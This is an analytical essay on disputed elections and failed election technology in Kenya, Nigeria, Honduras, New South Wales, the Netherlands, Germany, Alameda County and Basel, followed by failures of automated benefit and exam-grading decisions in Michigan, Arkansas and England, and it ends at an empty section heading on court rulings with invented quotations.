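The law in many countries would have supported Ndungu. *Lessons on the Use of Technology in Elections* (McDermott, Cox and Roblot, 2022) reports that the United States, Canada, Australia and the members of the Council of Europe annul elections only when a fault affected the outcome. This rule still allows annulment when a system prevents people from voting, as when a court voided council elections in New South Wales. Its weakness is that the institution accused of the fault often holds the only evidence of its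 effect, so an election would be less likely to be annulled if the commission lost its records.

Under the Kenyan rule, a failure of transmission can void an election regardless of the count, so a candidate who expects to lose has a reason to sabotage transmission. The majority's case is therefore stronger on the commission's refusal to open its servers to the court than on the late results alone. A saboteur could delay results by disabling a network, but only the commission could refuse the court access.

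The annulment did not give Kenya a result that both sides accepted. McDermott and colleagues explain that the commission could not technically or legally make all the changes the court wanted within 60 days, partly because the law sets long timelines for buying technology. Odinga refused to take part in the new election, and Kenyatta won it with about 98% of the vote.

Cheeseman and colleagues cite two opinion surveys by the polling company Ipsos. About two months after the August vote, just over half of Kenyans said they mostly or entirely failed to understand what had happened during the counting, and 49% believed that the declared winner had really won. Yet 58% agreed that elections using digital technology are "always more free and fair". People could evidently doubt one system's result and still trust such systems in general, the opposite of what Longoni and colleagues found with algorithms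 and benefits. However, the survey on who had won came after the annulment, so the 49% may reflect the judges' ruling as much as the missing forms.

### Kenya in 2022: was it publication that made the difference?

In August 2022 Odinga lost again, to William Ruto, by a much smaller margin. The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Odinga & 16 others v Ruto & 10 others* (2022) gives the declared result as 50.49% to 48.85%, a gap of about 233,000 votes. Ruto avoided a second round by roughly 70,000 votes.

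The commission was also publicly divided. As its chairperson prepared to announce the winner, four of the seven commissioners told the press on a hotel lawn that they would not "own" the result, and many Kenyans watched both scenes on a split screen. The four called the final tallying opaque. The next day one of them, Juliana Cherere, said that the candidates' percentages added up to 100.01%. She put the extra 0.01% at about 142,000 votes, but it was about 1,400 and was due to rounding.

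The judges unanimously upheld Kenya's 2022 presidential election, although the closer result and divided commission had made it look easier to overturn than the 2017 election. The most visible difference from 2017 was that the public could see the polling-station forms. The Carter Center (2022), an American organization that observed the election, reported that scans of 97.71% of the forms were on a public website less than 24 hours after voting closed. Newspapers, parties and members of the public could add up the results themselves instead of relying on the commission's totals.

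Publishing the forms changed what the losing side could plausibly allege. In 2017 Odinga could ask where the forms were, but in 2022 he had to argue that somebody had intercepted the forms on their way to the website, altered them and posted the altered versions. Publication alone could not disprove this, because the published forms could themselves be forgeries. But the allegation could be checked, because party agents had their own copies from the polling stations and the ballots were still in their boxes. According to Nation's *Judges*, a Kenyan newspaper report on the ruling, a court-ordered recount at a number of polling stations matched the forms at all but four.

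Odinga's evidence was also poor. The newspaper reports that the petitioners offered server logs from 2017 as proof of interference in 2022, and that the logs turned out to be fake. The case might have been closer with better evidence, even though every form was online.

The commission's cooperation probably mattered too. McDermott and colleagues say that training judges and election officials together before the vote made the audit of the commission's servers and logs faster and better. Unlike their predecessors in 2017, the judges had an audit to work with, though it evidently left them with concerns, since they made two recommendations about access to the servers.

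A change of judges is a weaker explanation. Three of the four who annulled the 2017 election, Philomena Mwilu, Smokin Wanjala and Isaac Lenaola, were still on the court in 2022 and voted to uphold that year's result. Politics may explain more of the public reaction. In 2017 Odinga ran against the sitting president, Kenyatta, who supported him in 2022. It was harder to persuade people that the state had rigged the vote for Ruto when the president had campaigned for Odinga.

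Three elections in one country are too few to separate these causes. Publishing the forms probably mattered a lot, because the recount could be checked against them and the most damaging complaint from 2017 no longer applied. But publication had this effect only because paper forms, agents' copies and ballots existed outside the website and the court could examine them. If the commission had posted the forms and then defied an order to open its servers, the judges might well have reached the same conclusion as in 2017.

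Winning in court did not establish public consent either. The judges acknowledged that some voters' reactions showed that the commission had not yet gained universal public trust.

### Nigeria in 2023: a promise outside the law

Before Nigeria's presidential election of 25 February 2023, its electoral commission repeatedly promised to upload a photograph of every polling unit's result sheet to a public website on election day. The presidential sheets did not upload as promised, and European Union observers reported that they began to appear only late that night. The commission blamed a technical problem, but it had uploaded sheets from the parliamentary elections held the same day, so supporters of the losing candidates asked why uploads had failed only for the most important contest.

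Officials continued adding up the results from the paper sheets at successive levels, and on 1 March the commission declared Bola Tinubu the winner with 36.6% of the vote. Atiku Abubakar, who had 29.1%, and Peter Obi, who had 25.4%, both challenged the result.

In September the Court of Appeal dismissed their petitions, and in October the Supreme Court agreed. The judges held that the law did not oblige the commission to transmit results electronically, and that the website let the public view results but was not part of the official tally. The Supreme Court accepted that the website's failure might reduce public confidence, but held that this was no reason to void the election. McDermott and colleagues had written in 2022 that Nigeria's law left election technology optional, while Kenya's made it compulsory and attached strict deadlines.

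The contrast suggests that the Kenyan annulment depended on more than the size of the fault. In both countries an election commission told voters that they would see the evidence and then failed to show it on time. Kenya's parliament had written that promise into law, and Nigeria's had not, so a Nigerian voter who relied on it had a grievance but no legal claim. (Nigerian lawmakers have since provided in law for paper forms to take over when electronic transmission fails.)

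The Nigerian ruling is reasonable as law. Party agents had been entitled to copies of the sheets, so candidates who doubted the totals could gather evidence without relying on the website. But the outcome did a poor job of securing losers' consent. The European Union observers concluded that the failure had badly damaged trust in the commission. If the commission had never promised same-day uploads, the same paper count would have disappointed fewer people.

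### Honduras in 2017 and 2025: a lead that changed during the count

Salvador Nasralla has lost two Honduran presidential elections in which the count was disputed. In the first, on 26 November 2017, he ran against the sitting president, Juan Orlando Hernández. Nasralla led by about five percentage points in the electoral tribunal's first published results, which covered a little over half the tally sheets. Updates then slowed, and on 29 November the computer system went down for several hours. Hernández moved ahead in the days around the failure and finished with 42.95% to Nasralla's 41.42%.

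Nasralla led before the crash and trailed after it, and many of his supporters concluded that the crash had caused the reversal. The sequence was suspicious but not conclusive, because late-reporting areas may have preferred Hernández. Irfan Nooruddin, a political scientist who analyzed the count for the Organization of American States (OAS), found that turnout and the vote swung abruptly after about two-thirds of the tally sheets were in. The change was so sharp that he rejected the claim that Hernández's party had won legitimately.

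A steady lead can look as suspicious as a shifting one. In Kenya in August 2017, Odinga's side complained that the two main candidates' shares stayed at 54% and 44% throughout the count. Shares settle quickly if thousands of polling stations report in a mixed order, and they drift if one region reports late. Neither pattern can prove fraud without a check against the original sheets.

The Honduran tribunal recounted the votes behind 4,753 tally sheets, found little change and declared Hernández the winner on 17 December. The OAS observers said the irregularities made it impossible to be certain who had won. The OAS secretary general called for a new election, but none was held. The United Nations human rights office later reported that at least 23 people died in the protests that followed the vote.

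The second disputed election was even closer. Hondurans voted on 30 November 2025, and the next day, with more than half the tally sheets processed, Nasry Asfura led Nasralla by 515 votes. The results website then went offline. The count stalled repeatedly over the following weeks. Election officials blamed a private contractor, and the rival parties' representatives on the electoral council quarreled in public. Nearly 2,800 tally sheets had inconsistencies that required a special review, and they held far more votes than the gap between the candidates.

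The council declared Asfura the winner on 24 December, with 40.3% to Nasralla's 39.5%. Nasralla rejected the result. The OAS observers called the delays unjustified but said they had seen no evidence that cast doubt on the outcome, a very different verdict from the one in 2017.

Comparing the two Honduran cases helps to distinguish a fault from the fraud that people infer from it. Both involved a tiny margin, a results website that stopped updating and a long wait, and in both the losing candidate alleged fraud. The public signs looked much the same to him and his supporters. Telling the cases apart required observers with access to the process, and their more favorable verdict in 2025 still did not persuade the loser.

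### Does election technology create the suspicion?

Cheeseman and colleagues argue that digital election technology often has the opposite of the effect its buyers want. They compare Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda, using observer reports, surveys, interviews and their own experience observing elections. Governments, donors and opposition parties come to expect technology to compensate for weak or partisan institutions. The more they expect, the more suspicious a breakdown looks, because people assume that the failure of such an expensive system, bought to prevent rigging, was no accident.

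The technology also makes accusations harder to judge. Most people can follow a dispute over paper ballots, but few can read a server log. In August 2017 the Kenyan opposition handed out what it said was a printed log of activity on the commission's servers, and none of the journalists, analysts and observers at the press conference had the skills to tell whether it was genuine. The data could not support the claim of hacking, but the claim had already spread by the time this emerged.

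Kenya's election equipment cost an estimated $120 million in 2013, or about $10 per voter, and donors had less to spend on observers to watch the count. The main domestic observer group had about 17,000 observers in 2007, and its successor had just over 7,000 in 2013. When the equipment failed that year, fewer people could say what had happened at the polling stations. Cheeseman and colleagues concede that this does not prove the equipment caused the cuts, though donor officials told them that buying it usually left less money for observation.

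Ghana did better. Its biometric kits, which identify voters by their fingerprints, malfunctioned in 2012, but an independent commission improved its procedures and there were far fewer problems in 2016. The main opposition party distrusted the commission's new head and built its own system, with trained agents photographing the result sheet at each polling station. The party won, so it never needed the photographs in court. If it had lost, it could have compared its total with the official one on election night instead of waiting for the commission's servers.

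There is also good evidence that technology can make elections more trustworthy. Even Cheeseman and colleagues accept that biometric registration can remove duplicate and dead voters from a register, and they quote Commonwealth observers who thought biometric voter cards had greatly improved the integrity of Nigeria's 2015 election. But European Union observers found that 91% of the machines in that election failed to verify voters' identities consistently. A field experiment during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election gives stronger evidence. Before the count, Michael Callen and James Long told officials at randomly chosen polling centers that researchers would photograph the posted results. They reported in 2015 that the announcement reduced theft of election materials by about 60% and votes for politically connected candidates by about 25%.

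Kenya's history is also awkward for the argument. The country's worst post-election violence followed the 2007 count, before electronic transmission existed. Suspicion was already present and led to the adoption of the technology. Cheeseman and colleagues acknowledge that many of the elections they discuss would probably have been no better without the technology.

The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile when actual fraud is considered separately from voters' belief in fraud. A camera can deter an official from changing a form regardless of what voters think of the camera, and a failed upload can convince voters of fraud even if no form was changed. The benefits office faces the same problem because its AI makes fewer wrongful refusals than its caseworkers but attracts more distrust.

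The type of technology also matters. The Afghan photographs, the Ghanaian party's tally and Kenya's 2022 website all gave more people copies of a paper record, so the evidence could survive a failure of the commission's servers. In Kenya in 2017, the public first got typed figures that nobody could check against a complete set of forms. Cheeseman and colleagues are most persuasive about systems like the 2017 one, particularly when people already suspect the commission of serving the government.

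| Election | Fault | Winning margin (points) | Independent records | Access given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya 2013 | Transmission stopped; rejected ballots multiplied by eight | 6.8 | Paper forms; opposition agents missing at over 10% of stations | Court-ordered check of forms | Upheld |
| Kenya 2017 | Thousands of forms missing at declaration | 9.5 | Paper forms, some without security features | Server logs withheld despite court order | Annulled; loser boycotted new vote |
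| Kenya 2022 | No general breakdown; four commissioners disowned the tally | 1.6 | Forms online, agents' copies, ballots | Server audit and partial recount | Upheld |
| Nigeria 2023 | Presidential result sheets uploaded late | 7.5 | Paper sheets and agents' copies | Sheets online, but late | Upheld |
| Honduras 2017 | Slow count; system down for hours | 1.5 | Paper tally sheets and party copies | Partial recount | Stood; deadly protests |
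| Honduras 2025 | Website offline; count took over three weeks | 0.7 | Paper tally sheets and party copies | Special review of inconsistent sheets | Stood; loser rejected it |

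## Voting machines and internet voting that failed or could not be checked

When transmission failed in Kenya, Nigeria and Honduras, there were still paper ballots to count. Electronic voting can fail earlier, before there is a reliable record of what voters wanted. A system may prevent people from voting, or it may accept their votes but leave no evidence that it recorded them correctly. The Australian state of New South Wales had both problems in the same election. Like the other systems described here, the one it used was ordinary software rather than AI.

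### Shut out in New South Wales

New South Wales had offered internet voting through its iVote platform at state elections since 2011, but only to certain groups of voters. For the council elections of 4 December 2021, held during the pandemic, the state opened it to anyone who would be outside their council area on the day. Voters cast 652,983 votes online, according to the computer scientist Vanessa Teague, nearly three times as many as at the 2019 state election. *iVote, the 2021 NSW Government Elections and the Future of Internet Voting* (Miragliotta and Murray, 2022) reports that demand was more than 100,000 votes higher than the electoral commission had planned and tested for. The server faltered twice on polling day, and many people who had registered never received the credential they needed to vote.

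About 20,000 registered users were in that position, and about half of them probably voted on paper instead. Teague thinks the other half were unlikely to be a random selection, because people who could get to a polling place at short notice were probably healthier, better off and less constrained by work or caring for others. If so, the failure disproportionately affected the people for whom internet voting was most useful, although Teague acknowledges that there is no demographic data to confirm this.

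The New South Wales commission investigated its own failure, published the findings, and asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on three contests whose results the missing votes might have changed. The judge had the commission's own estimate of the failure's effect. Kenya's commission, by contrast, had defended its 2017 result and denied the court access to its servers.

### Missing voters and margins

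In New South Wales, voters rank the candidates. Officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes and pass those ballots to each voter's next choice, then repeat this until they have filled every seat. A tiny gap early in the count can therefore decide who wins. The NSW Electoral Commission's *iVote system performance issue* (2021) illustrates this with an invented mayoral race in which five candidates start with 10, 12, 12, 10 and 9 votes. The candidate with 9 is excluded, and those votes all pass to one of the candidates with 10, who eventually wins with 29 of the 53 votes. If the excluded candidate had received one more vote, three candidates would have tied for last place, and the eventual winner might have been excluded by lot.

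In Ward A of Shellharbour, a city south of Sydney, 54 people could not vote through iVote. McCullough Robertson's *Elections to be rerun for three local councils following technical glitch* (2022) describes how the court compared this number with the four-vote margin between the last two candidates. If all 54 ballots had gone to one or the other of those two, the trailing candidate would have needed at least 30 to move ahead. If each ballot were equally likely to go to either candidate, that would happen about one time in four.

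The real chance was lower, presumably because many of the 54 would have supported other candidates. To estimate it, the commission drew 54 ballots at random from the 2,772 that iVote users had cast in the ward, added them to the 13,138 valid ballots, and reran the count. It did this 1,000 times, and a different set of councillors won in 70 of the counts, or 7%.

| Contest | Voters shut out | Smallest gap in the count | Different result, per 1,000 simulations | Result voided |
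|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempsey | 34 | 1 | 610 | Yes |
| Singleton | 55 | 3 | 432 | Yes |
| Shellharbour Ward A | 54 | 4 | 70 | Yes |
| Hay | 6 | 4 | 7 | No |
| Kiama | 57 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Liverpool South | 661 | 1 | 0 | No |

As the table shows, the smallest gap in a count is, on its own, a poor guide to whether missing votes changed the result. The gap is often between two candidates who would both lose anyway, so it doesn't matter which of them is eliminated first. In Liverpool South, the missing voters outnumbered the smallest gap by 661 to 1, yet no simulation changed the result. In Kempsey, by contrast, the declared councillors would probably not all have won if everyone had been able to vote.

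Teague considers the results highly uncertain in many other councils too. The simulations give little support to this, but they assume that the missing voters would have voted like other iVote users in their area, which could be wrong if the people shut out were as unusual as Teague suspects. The number of missing voters was also an estimate. ITPro's *Supreme Court rules NSW elections void after IT glitch* gives a preliminary figure of 122 for the Shellharbour ward, apparently from before the commission had checked who voted on paper.

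In March 2022 Justice Robert Beech-Jones ruled that the three contests were void because the missing votes had a "real potential" to affect at least one seat in each. He did not require a changed result to be more likely than not, and in Shellharbour it was 93% likely that the same people would have won.

The judge also voided the election of every councillor in the three contests, including those who had won easily. If voters had filled only the last seat again, the largest group could have won it, whereas proportional representation is meant to give smaller groups a share of the seats. Beech-Jones called the councillors "completely innocent" and accepted that new elections would probably reduce public faith in the electoral process, but he gave priority to having councils that voters had properly elected. Miragliotta and Murray point out that turnout tends to fall at elections held outside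 the usual schedule, so a rerun does not reproduce the original electorate.

This method works only when an institution knows how many votes are missing. Teague was more worried about the votes that arrived, because voters and observers had no real way to verify that iVote had recorded and decrypted them properly. In 2015 Teague and Alex Halderman had shown that an attacker on the internet could take over a voting session and substitute a different vote. If someone had done that in 2021, the commission would have had no figure like 54 to compare with the margin. The commission dropped iVote for the 2023 state election because it did not have time to set up and test a new version, so the court never had to decide what to do about votes that nobody could check.

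### The Netherlands: withdrawn without a proven error

Dutch officials withdrew their voting machines without any such breakdown. By 2006 roughly 90% of voters used one model, made by the Dutch company Nedap, and most people trusted it. Voters pressed a button for their candidate, and the machine stored the votes electronically, with no paper record, and printed the totals at the end of the day.

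That year a campaign group called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers obtained some of the machines and took them apart. In October 2006 it demonstrated on national television that someone with a few minutes alone with a machine could replace the chips holding its software so that it reported false totals. The group also picked up radio signals from an unmodified machine several meters away. The signal changed when the display showed an accented letter, which one large party had in its name, so an eavesdropper could tell when somebody voted for that party.

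The government tightened security on the Nedap machines for the parliamentary election that November, and withdrew its approval of another manufacturer's touchscreens because their signals carried even further. In September 2007 an official commission recommended going back to paper ballots, and the government said it would withdraw the rules under which it had approved the machines. It considered having a machine in the polling station print each ballot, but in 2008 it chose paper ballots marked in pencil and counted by hand.

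Nobody had shown that tampering changed a national result, and no major party refused to accept the outcome in 2006, but voters no longer had a good basis for trusting the machines in the next election. Until then, they had relied on the word of the manufacturer and the officials who certified the equipment. The campaigners undermined that assurance without proving fraud, by showing that a rigged machine could look exactly like one that had not been rigged. Officials then had no way to prove that their own machines were sound.

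The Dutch system failed only partly because people couldn't check it. Its radio signals also threatened the secrecy of the vote, which a paper record would not have fixed. The signals were also an important reason the government gave up on printing ballots by machine. Timing probably helped the Dutch. If a party had given the same demonstration the morning after losing by a few hundred votes, the government would have had to defend a result for which it had no independent evidence.

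### Germany: checking without expert knowledge

The legal argument against such machines went furthest in Germany, where about two million people voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. Two voters, Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, challenged the use of the machines, and on 3 March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it had been unconstitutional.

The court relied on the principle that elections are public, and held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. With a paper ballot, a voter can see what she has marked, watch the ballot go into the box and stay for the count. With the Nedap machine, she could see only that it had registered a choice, and she could not check the printed totals against the votes.

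Certification and security seals could not make up for this, in the court's view, because they ask citizens to trust the authorities that citizens are supposed to be checking. That makes the ruling far more demanding than the approach in New South Wales. Beech-Jones asked whether a known fault might have changed who won. The German judges found a violation without any sign of a fault. In the terms used earlier, the machines lacked normative legitimacy even though most voters who used them had no complaint. (The rule covers elections only, but the same reasoning would trouble a benefits office that answered every doubt about its AI by citing an expert's certificate.)

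The judges nevertheless left the 2005 result in place, so the Wiesners won on the principle but got no new election. The judges had no indication that any machine had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated one, and they gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in office. Their decision removed most of the incentive to search for procedural flaws that a stricter remedy would have given losing parties.

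### Alameda County: the evidence disappeared

A California court threw out an election result because the evidence was gone. Measure R, on the November 2004 ballot in Berkeley, in Alameda County, would have loosened local rules on medical marijuana dispensaries. It lost by fewer than 200 votes. People at the polls had voted on touchscreens that produced no paper ballot.

Supporters of the measure asked for a recount. The county could reprint the machines' stored totals, but that would only repeat any error in them. So the supporters also asked for the machines' internal logs and backup records, and sued when the county refused.

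During the case, the county returned the machines to their manufacturer. When investigators later looked for the 2004 data, they could recover none from 462 of the 482 machines. In 2007 a judge voided the result and ordered the county to put the measure to voters again.

The judge could not compare the number of missing votes with the margin, as Beech-Jones later did, because there was no way to tell how many votes were wrong. The number might well have been zero. But if the supporters had been required to prove an error, the county would have won because it had failed to keep the records. By voiding the result, the judge instead put the burden on the side that had controlled the evidence, as Kenya's Supreme Court did ten years later.

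The remedy was also less disruptive, because repeating a vote on a local measure removes nobody from office, whereas the German court would have had to dissolve a parliament. Berkeley voters approved a similar measure in 2008, but that does not show that the 2004 count was wrong, since opinions and turnout can change a good deal in four years.

### Basel 2026: votes that nobody could open

The most recent serious failure happened in a system with much better safeguards. On 8 March 2026, about 10,300 citizens living abroad could vote online in a referendum in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt (Swissinfo, *E-voting debacle in Basel*, 2026). The system, run by Swiss Post, received 2,048 votes, but the canton could not decrypt any of them.

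Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), a security researcher's analysis based on official statements and the system's published code, explains what probably happened. The software encrypts each vote so that officials cannot read it early. Opening the electronic ballot box requires a secret key, which the software derives from long passwords held by members of an electoral board. The canton most likely kept these passwords on three encrypted USB sticks, and all three stopped working. The software had erased its own copies of the passwords as a precaution, and they were too long to guess, so the votes were intact but officials could not decrypt them.

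The researcher, who ranks first in Swiss Post's reward program for finding flaws, doubts that three secure sticks could fail together by accident. Such devices commonly erase themselves after several wrong PINs, so someone with access could have destroyed the passwords on purpose. This is plausible, but if the sticks were the same model and were prepared and stored together, a shared defect or the same mishandling could also explain all three failures. According to Swissinfo, public prosecutors reported an initial suspicion of electoral fraud and opened a criminal investigation.

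Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* (2026) reported that the canton warned the public about the problem on 6 March, two days before the vote, and advised people to vote in person if they could. This was of little use to voters living on other continents.

The lost votes could not have changed any result in the canton. The closest question was a proposed climate fund, which lost by 33,938 votes to 27,280, according to Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026). If all 2,048 lost votes had been in favor, it would still have lost by 4,610 votes. But the canton's results include only 920 ballots from citizens abroad. If nearly all the lost votes also came from citizens abroad, about two-thirds of those who tried to vote did not have their votes counted.

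A test based on margins does not help these people. One of them, who lives in Alsace, complained to the cantonal government, which agreed that it had violated her political rights. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that she then asked the Federal Supreme Court to order the government to address whether officials had been careless. The court declared her complaint inadmissible because she had already obtained the finding she originally asked for.

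The wide margin did not end the suspicion either. A member of the cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, asked two questions that did not depend on who won: whether the government could rule out a cyberattack with complete certainty, and whether anyone had tried to open the electronic ballot box too early.

So far the damage seems mostly confined to Basel, where the trial was still suspended at the end of November. Inside IT reports that five other cantons offered online voting in that month's referendums and want to expand it. In Neuchâtel, which had just reintroduced it, 51% of people registered for the online system voted online, while turnout across the canton was 42%. Geneva's parliament has approved a return to online voting from June 2027, using the same Swiss Post system, according to ICTjournal's *Genève prépare le retour du vote électronique* (2026).

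This looks unlike the algorithmic transference that Longoni and colleagues found, in which one system's failure made people doubt others. Officials could blame Basel's USB sticks rather than the shared system, which may have kept doubt from spreading. But governments and a parliament made the decisions to expand, and the people who most distrust online voting are unlikely to register for it. A survey of all voters could find more distrust.

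### Is paper the only answer?

Many computer scientists and election campaigners conclude from cases like these that only paper can make an election transparent. Paper ballots that voters have checked are evidence independent of the software, so people can recount them even if every machine was faulty. Recounting takes patience but no technical skill, so any party can find supporters able to do it. Changing thousands of ballots in hundreds of places also takes many accomplices, whereas one flaw in a central system can affect every vote.

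The German ruling requires a check that ordinary citizens can perform. It mentions machines that print a paper record as one way to provide that check, but in principle it allows another method that meets the same standard. It therefore does not quite require paper, although it is often cited in support of such a requirement. Supporters of verifiable electronic voting say they have, or nearly have, another method that meets the standard.

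In the Swiss system, each voter receives by post a printed sheet with a different code beside every possible answer. After she votes, the system sends back a code. If she voted yes and the code matches the one printed beside yes, she knows that a virus on her computer did not change her vote, because the virus had no access to the printed codes and could not have displayed the right one. After voting closes, the software shuffles and decrypts the ballots and produces mathematical proofs that it did not add, drop or alter any. Auditors can check these proofs with separate software.

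Any voter can compare two codes, but very few can judge the proofs, so the system probably fails the German test at the counting stage. Its supporters can fairly answer that no voter checks a whole national paper count either, since each sees one polling station and relies on strangers for the rest. But those strangers are easier to replace in a paper count, because a party that distrusts it can train a few thousand members to watch, while it cannot train them to audit cryptography. When specialists disagree, most voters can only choose whom to believe, as Kenyan journalists found when the opposition gave them a server log.

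Openness helps, though it doesn't remove that dependence. In 2019 Teague and three colleagues found serious cryptographic errors in the Swiss system of the time, whose source code was available. The commission in New South Wales, where people could be jailed for sharing iVote's code, then announced that iVote had the same problems. Switzerland later reassessed its system and regulations, and Swiss Post still invites people to attack the system. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) says the latest test found no critical flaw but one high-risk issue. This may show that the system keeps improving, but the testers could have missed other flaws.

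Basel exposed a different weakness. A voter there could have confirmed that her codes matched and still lost her vote, because the codes don't show whether a vote can be retrieved after it is submitted. Verifiability protects against undetected changes to votes, but it could not prevent three USB sticks from failing. Paper ballots can also be lost, but no one needs a password to read them.

Modern elections already depend on computers to collect and present results, as Reversemode points out in objecting to the demand for paper. The objection is weak because computers can carry copies of paper records, as they did in Kenya in 2022, instead of holding the only record, as the machines in the Netherlands and Alameda County did.

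A stronger reply is that internet voting should be compared with postal voting, not with dropping a ballot into a box in front of witnesses. About 96% of the voters whose ballots Basel-Stadt counted in March 2026 had voted by post. They could not watch their envelopes travel to the counting center, and most would never learn if theirs went missing. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted a similar compromise in 2013, when it upheld postal voting for anyone who wants it, reasoning that wider participation can justify some loss of secrecy and public scrutiny.

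The case for paper is therefore very strong in polling stations, where a printed or hand-marked ballot costs little and the voter is there to check it. It is weaker for citizens abroad, whose ballot papers may arrive too late to return, and for people who cannot see a ballot paper. When New South Wales suspended iVote, Miragliotta and Murray report, the charity Vision Australia objected that blind voters could no longer vote in secret without another person's help. A motion in Basel's parliament, Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Anzug betreffend Abstimmungsmöglichkeiten für Menschen mit einer Behinderung und Auslandsschweizer Stimmberechtigte* (2026), made the same complaint after the canton suspended its trial. With paper alone, voters who cannot see the ballot must tell someone else how they want to vote and trust that person to mark it correctly, with no code to compare afterwards.

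## Failures of automated decisions in benefits, exams, courts and voter lists

Officials in Basel-Stadt knew exactly how many votes they had lost, because all 2,048 were in one unopened electronic ballot box. A benefits office that refuses people one at a time has no similar count of its wrong refusals, because they look the same as correct ones, while its portal works and its letters go out on schedule.

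Appeals give a distorted picture of how often an office makes errors. Suppose half of the 40 people whom the office wrongly refused appeal, along with 5% of the 1,960 whom it rightly refused. A tribunal that never made mistakes would hear 118 appeals and allow 20 of them, or 17%, although only 2% of the refusals were wrong. If ten judges shared the work, each would hear about 12 appeals and allow two, which none of them would find unusual. Somebody has to pool the cases to see a pattern, and then allow for the higher appeal rate among people with good cases.

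### Michigan's fraud accusations

On 1 October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began letting a computer system called MiDAS decide, with no human backup, whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS was closer to ordinary software than to modern AI. It ran unsupervised until 7 August 2015 and judged cases going back to 2007, according to Government Technology. It took more than three years for anyone to properly examine the cases together. The agency later acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people, some of whom also faced criminal charges. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes fines of tens of thousands of dollars against innocent people.

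Administrative law judges who heard appeals mentioned faulty data in many of their decisions, and FOX 17, a local television station, ran a series of reports on the problem. In the fall of 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. The state auditor then reviewed the appeals and found that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of them, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time.

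Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016 that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that a state review of some of them found it wrong 93% of the time. The 8% was therefore informative about everyone else, even if innocent people are the likeliest to appeal.

The 93% must cover only roughly 22,000 of the 53,633 cases, since it corresponds to about 20,000 false accusations. People had played some part in about 28,000 others, and the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it reexamined in early 2017, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for the rest, about two in three of the accusations in the two groups were false. The groups may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap between 93% and 47.5%. Still,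 a promise that people will double-check automated decisions is much less reassuring when nearly half of the reexamined fraud findings that involved people were reversed.

The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, and the agency later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan.

Arkansas used an algorithm to cut a disabled woman's home care, and she could not tell why. Longoni and colleagues adapted her case for their experiment. Legal Aid of Arkansas took up her case along with others and sued. The lawsuit revealed errors in how the algorithm handled diabetes and cerebral palsy, which no patient could have found by reading her own letter. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the method because officials had not given the public proper notice of it.

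### England's exam grades

England abandoned its exam grading algorithm four days after students saw their results. The government had cancelled the 2020 summer exams because of the pandemic, so teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then adjusted the estimates using a statistical formula based mainly on the rankings and each school's past results. A brilliant pupil at a school that had never produced a top grade could easily miss one, whatever grade her teachers had estimated.

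Students received their A-level grades, which decide most English university places, on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1% of 700,000 teacher assessments and raised 2.2%, according to AACRAO's *Almost 40% of teacher A-level assessments downgraded*, which reprints a Guardian report. Research Professional News (2020) reported that it had lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. Even the last group included about 1,400 assessments, so newspapers had many sympathetic cases to report. Pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds fared worst.

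Ofqual published the 39.1% figure itself, but others had already given warning. HEPI's *The exams catastrophe* (2020) traces the earliest public sign to a comment on a 15 June report by FFT Education Datalab, a research group. The comment suggested that about 37% of GCSE grades, for exams taken at 16, might be lowered. Six days before A-level results day, the Guardian reported that nearly 40% of A-level grades would be lowered. Ofqual itself had told the education department on 16 March that moderating teachers' estimates would be "challenging, if not impossible", according to evidence that an MP quoted in the House of Commons' *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020).

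Officials at first defended the grades. Prime Minister Boris Johnson called them "robust". Ofqual argued that using teachers' estimates unadjusted would undermine confidence, because the share of A* grades, the highest, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Four days after results day, the government announced that students would get their teachers' grades instead, according to the Commons Education Committee's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020). FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco* reports that in September Ofqual's chair told MPs it had been a "fundamental mistake" to think the public would ever accept the algorithm.

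Ofqual had a good statistical argument. Many teachers had probably been generous, so the 39.1% is not an error rate, and the overall distribution of grades looked plausible. But nobody could tell a student who had lost a university place whether her own grade was a mistake, because she had never sat the exam that would have settled what she deserved. Michigan, by contrast, could reopen a fraud case and check the claimant's records.

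Timing probably explains much of the speed of the collapse. Michigan's letters went out over 22 months to people who did not know one another, while hundreds of thousands of English students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. The remedy was also unusually easy to accept because students whose grades the formula had raised kept them, so hardly anyone lost by the change. Universities, however, suddenly had more qualified applicants than they had planned for. The new grades were less realistic as a set by Ofqual's own measure, but far fewer people wanted to dispute them.

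### Court rulings with invented quotations

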